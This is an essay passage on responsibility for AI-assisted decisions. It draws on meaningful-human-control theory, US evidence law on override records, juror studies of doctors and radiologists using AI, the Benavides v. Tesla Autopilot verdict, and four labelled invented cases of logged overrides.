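In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), written largely with weapons in mind, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for designing systems that stay under such control. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The second, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

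A name beside an entry doesn't satisfy the second condition. Suppose a hospital buys a model that performs badly on children, and the developer tells the purchasing manager but nobody tells the doctors. A doctor who signs off a child's dose can be traced through the log, but she doesn't understand the system's limits and had no particular reason to suspect them. The purchasing manager understands them but never appears in the log. The two conditions help an investigator work out whom to look for, but they don't settle how to divide responsibility when several people qualify.

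#### The duties of a supervisor

Others think that a professional who agrees to supervise a system takes on a supervisor's duties, including answering for what she lets through. In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this role responsibility, the sense in which a ship's captain is responsible for his passengers' safety because of his post. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight however much of it the autopilot handles, and as Elish acknowledges, the courts have consistently upheld this. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, similarly said that a doctor who follows an AI system's advice should be able to give a rationale for doing so, and that one who departs from it should document why.

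There are good reasons to hold supervisors responsible. A patient relies on her doctor, who, unlike the AI's developer, can examine her. If supervisors could excuse themselves by blaming the AI, supervision, which exists to catch the AI's errors, would catch fewer of them.

But a captain can refuse to leave harbour, whereas a nurse whose hospital installs an AI system three years after hiring her did not agree to its error rate or to the number of outputs she must check. The role argument seems strongest where the operator controls the pace of the work and can decline a case without penalty, while Elish's argument seems strongest where the employer sets the pace. Accepting a role also brings a duty to speak up when the job can't be done properly. If a reviewer emails her manager that she can't read 400 outputs a shift, and the manager does nothing, a later inquiry will learn more about responsibility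 from that email than from any of the reasons she entered.

### How American courts treat these records

American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove that it is true. Business records are an exception, because organisations depend on them and so have a motive to keep them accurate. Under Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, someone with knowledge must have supplied the information at or near the time, and the organisation must have kept the record in the course of its regular activity and routinely made such records. A judge can still exclude the record if the opponent shows that its source or the way it was prepared makes it untrustworthy.

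The leading case on the limits of the business records exception is *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943). After a train hit a car at a level crossing in Massachusetts, the driver sued over his own injuries and his wife's death. Two days after the accident, the train's engineer had given a signed statement to a railroad official and a representative of the state's utilities commission. He died before the trial, and the railroad offered the statement in its defence. The Supreme Court held that it was inadmissible. A railroad needs payrolls and bills of lading to run trains, but the "primary utility" of accident statements "is in litigating, not in railroading", Justice William O. Douglas wrote. He added that if regularly taking such statements were enough to make them admissible, any company could get its own version of its accidents into evidence.

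The reason a doctor routinely records for an override is much closer to a payroll record. She enters it while treating the patient, before anyone is hurt, and her colleagues may rely on it. The patient's lawyer could still argue that it is untrustworthy by showing that the doctor chose the same option for every warning, or that the menu had no accurate option. Even if the judge admits the record as evidence, the jury doesn't have to believe it.

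A statement that the hospital's risk manager takes from her two days after an injury seems similar to the engineer's statement, even if a policy requires it. Later courts have accepted some reports written after an accident. In *Lewis v. Baker* (1975), a federal appeals court accepted railroad reports on a brakeman's injury, partly because the employees who prepared them had not been involved in the accident and had no fault to hide.

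The hearsay rules matter most when someone offers a record in her own favour. They don't treat a party's own statement as hearsay when her opponent offers it against her, or an employee's statement about her work, made while she is employed, when the opponent offers it against her employer. A patient can therefore usually quote a doctor's entry against both the doctor and the hospital, but the doctor needs an exception to quote it in her own defence. She can still testify in person. An operator who knows about this imbalance has a reason to write as little as she can.

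Another exception covers statements of a person's present intention or motive, but not statements of what she remembers. "Will check potassium on Thursday" could be admitted as evidence that she intended to check it. "I prescribed it because his potassium was fine", written the following week, falls outside the exception because it describes a memory. American evidence law, for its own reasons, makes roughly the same distinction that Ericsson and Simon made between concurrent and retrospective reports.

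Many American courts hold that data a machine generates on its own isn't hearsay, because no person made a statement, though a party must still show that the machine records accurately. A single line of an event log can therefore need two kinds of proof, one for the automatic timestamp and one for the reason typed beside it.

### How potential jurors judge doctors who use AI

In a lawsuit against a doctor, jurors may decide whether her conduct was reasonable, usually after hearing experts on the standard of care. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) tested how laypeople make this judgement. Each person in a representative sample of 2,000 American adults read one of four versions of a story. An AI system recommended either standard or nonstandard treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment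 harmed the patient.

When the AI system recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended nonstandard care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care gained no similar protection. Participants seem to have cared both whether the doctor followed accepted practice and whether she followed the AI, so a doctor who did only one gained little.

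In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues varied the AI's finding instead. Participants read about a patient who was suing a radiologist for missing an abnormality on a scan, which was a brain bleed for 652 people and lung cancer for 682. Some participants also learned either that 1% of the AI's all-clear results were wrong or that half of its alarms were false.

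| What the AI system did | Sided against the radiologist, brain bleed | Sided against the radiologist, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| Also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Also found nothing; 1% of all-clears wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| Flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| Flagged it; half of alarms false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A logged alarm that the radiologist dismissed clearly hurt her case. Agreeing with the AI did not reliably protect her unless participants also heard how rarely it missed anything, and even then only the brain bleed result is large enough to rule out chance. Telling participants the false-alarm rate also made a big difference in the brain bleed case, but little in the cancer case. An employer who wants a fair hearing for its staff should keep the system's error rates for the period with the log, because "AI flagged, radiologist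 dismissed" means something very different when half the flags are wrong.

Participants read short descriptions online on their own, without hearing witnesses or deliberating as a jury. The descriptions didn't include a reason recorded by the doctor. Researchers could easily add one and compare verdicts when the log contains a stock phrase, a specific explanation, an explanation added later, or no explanation.

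### The Key Largo crash

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to divide fault between a driver and a carmaker. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts that the two sides largely agreed on before trial.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla on a rural road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. This driver-assistance system steered within the lane and controlled the speed, but required him to watch the road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour there, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone, bent to pick it up and drove through a stop sign at a T-junction into a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

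#### What the driver said

McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking," and said he had dropped his phone. He told police that he had been using "cruise control" and that he hit the brakes the minute he sat up. According to the court's summary, he failed to brake before the impact, so he may have sat up too late to brake, or he may have been remembering braking after the impact.

At the trial six years later, he emphasized the car more in his explanation. "I trusted the technology too much," he testified, according to AP's *Looming over two cases threatening Musk's car company is a single question*. He also said he had grown too comfortable with the car and expected it to help if he made a mistake, according to courtroom notes in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025).

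The first account is good evidence about the phone, because he gave it within minutes and it incriminated him. The later one could be a reason he worked out afterwards or picked up during years of litigation, but it doesn't contradict the first. Dropping a phone explains why he looked down, and trust in the car might explain why he kept looking down at 62 miles per hour.

The car's records give his later account some support. In the three months he owned it, he had 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and resuming Autopilot. On the final drive he had already had one strikeout, and one more chime would have given him another. This is consistent with him relying on the system while his attention was elsewhere. It also makes it hard for him to claim he didn't know the system required attention. And it counts against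 Tesla, which had recorded the misuse but neither retrained him nor significantly restricted his use of the feature.

McGee conceded both conditions for blame. He testified that he knew before the crash that reacting to a stop sign was his job, not the car's, and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the collision. He had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed.

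#### What the car recorded

The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no audible alert about them and did not apply its emergency brakes. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) said the detection ran in a "shadow mode" that collected data for future features and could not brake or steer. An entry showing that a system detected something therefore doesn't establish that the system could act on it or that it alerted the driver.

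Accounts differ on how many warnings McGee received. According to the court's order, a visual alert about 66 seconds before the crash told him that cruise control would not brake, and he received no other alerts before the accident, but the order also mentions a visual alert when Autopilot aborted 1.65 seconds before impact. Tesla counted one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. The longer period may explain some of the difference.

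The most detailed record of one fatal Tesla crash almost didn't reach the jury. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla's servers immediately after the crash and marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla said for years that it didn't have the data, but in 2024 a hacker working for the victims' side found the deleted material on a copy of the car's Autopilot computer, along with proof that Tesla had received the snapshot. The resulting video shows the car detecting a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet away, less than two seconds before the collision. Tesla's lawyer argued from the video that an attentive driver had time to react, while the victims' lawyer said it showed that the car had failed to warn the driver.

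A statement prepared for the lawsuit proved less reliable than the data. A Tesla technician had signed an affidavit saying he never powered up the Autopilot computer when police brought it to him. He testified that Tesla's legal team wrote the affidavit and that he hadn't reviewed it carefully, according to CleanTechnica. Tesla withdrew his account after finding evidence that the computer had been transmitting data during the inspection. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the snapshot intentionally, but ordered the company to pay what the victims had spent recovering the data.

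#### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% to blame, Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reported. The jury assigned the other 67% to McGee, who had already settled with the victims. Tesla owed $243 million, made up of $200 million in punitive damages and its share of the compensation.

The verdict doesn't show which design flaw persuaded the jurors. The victims' side argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, monitored drivers better, and made the car warn or brake. Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash, that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented it, and that the dispute over the data had prejudiced the jury. Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026 and wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

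Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) makes a similar argument against the punitive award. The case was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), so the division of fault could change.

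On its face, the verdict supports both sides of the argument about crumple zones. The jury assigned two thirds of the blame to McGee, the driver, but he had far more knowledge and control than the operators at Three Mile Island, and the jury also found Tesla partly at fault. In Tempe, by contrast, prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber, and a criminal court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty rather than split fault by percentage as a civil jury can. The victims in Key Largo were also bystanders. If McGee had sued over his own injuries, the same percentages would have left him with nothing in most states, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*.

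### Four invented records

The following cases are invented, and in each of them somebody is harmed.

#### A true fact

An AI system recommends halving a patient's dose of digoxin, a heart drug, because an old test showed poor kidney function and he has just started an antibiotic that raises digoxin levels. The doctor keeps the full dose and records "kidney function normal" as the reason, which yesterday's test confirms. The antibiotic then raises the patient's digoxin to a toxic level.

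The entry shows that the doctor knew kidney function mattered, and she was right about it. It doesn't show that kidney function was her reason for keeping the dose, or that she considered the antibiotic at all. If both reasons were on her screen, her failure to mention the antibiotic suggests that she missed it, though she would also have left it out if the form had room for only one short phrase. An investigator needs the exact output, a replay of what was visible without scrolling, and her account from memory before she sees either.

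If the antibiotic was in plain view, the developer bears little responsibility. If it appeared only after a click, the developer's layout contributed, and perhaps so did the hospital's choice of that layout. Nobody could tell from the doctor's three words which was the case.

#### A promise not kept

A doctor overrides a warning that taking two drugs together can dangerously raise potassium, and types "will check potassium in three days". Nobody does the test, and on the eighth day the patient collapses with a very high potassium level.

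This record supports a firmer conclusion, because she named the risk and the precaution in her own words. She can't plausibly claim she didn't know about the risk, and the hospital can ask her why the test didn't happen. But the missing test doesn't prove that she never meant to order it. The laboratory may have lost the sample, the patient may have refused to come, or she may have handed over to a colleague who never saw the note. The order history, laboratory records and handover notes would help to settle this. A medical expert would also have to say whether a test on day three would have shown the rise, because if not, missing it made no difference.

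The hospital's share of responsibility depends on what it knew. If it had found in its own audits that most such promises are not kept, and still had no reminder system, it was relying on a precaution it knew to be weak. The developer is probably not at fault, unless the screen displayed "monitoring arranged" when the software had only stored her sentence.

#### An acceptance with no reason

A caseworker accepts a system's recommendation to stop a family's housing benefit. She has not opened the file, and the system has mixed up two people with the same name. The log contains her name, the word "accepted" and an interval of 11 seconds.

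The caseworker let the output stand, so her act was part of the cause, but it is unknown whether she exercised any judgement. The unopened file makes a review less likely but doesn't rule one out, as the earlier calculation with opened and unopened files showed. An investigator should find out how many cases she had that day, how often her colleagues open files, and what instructions they had. The investigator could also mix this case into the normal work of twenty other caseworkers, with safeguards so that nobody acts on it. If eighteen of them accept it, it is hard to single her out, although all nineteen may have been careless.

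That result would suggest that the employer is responsible, because it set the workload and asked for no explanation. The developer is responsible for the mix-up if its software matched people by name alone, but perhaps not if the employer supplied records with no dates of birth. In this case, the log is more useful for starting an investigation of the organisation than for judging the caseworker.

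#### A reason added after harm

A radiologist dismisses an AI alarm on a chest scan without giving a reason. Eight months later, another hospital diagnoses lung cancer, and the patient complains. The next day, the radiologist adds "consistent with old scar" to the record, and the software records the date of the entry.

The entry is evidence of how she now defends her reading, but it is very weak evidence of what she thought eight months earlier, even if she is completely honest, because she now knows which shadow mattered. Records from the time of the reading are stronger evidence. If the log shows that she opened a scan from two years before when she made the reading, and her original report mentions scarring, her explanation becomes quite credible. If she first opened the old scan after the complaint, it might show that her reading was defensible, but it can't have been her reason for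 it. A blind reading by other radiologists would test whether the mistake was easy to make.

The developer's alarm was correct this time, so the developer probably bears little responsibility, unless so many earlier alarms were false that radiologists had good reason to discount them. The hospital should explain why its software let the radiologist dismiss an alarm without giving a reason, and say whether anyone had reviewed how often staff did so.

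In an American court, she would have trouble getting the added note admitted as a business record, for much the same reason the railroad did in *Palmer*. The patient's lawyer could probably use the note against her. If she had changed the date to make the note look eight months old, that would be a serious wrong in itself, and jurors would have good reason to doubt the rest of her testimony, but they couldn't infer from the false date that she had misread the scan.
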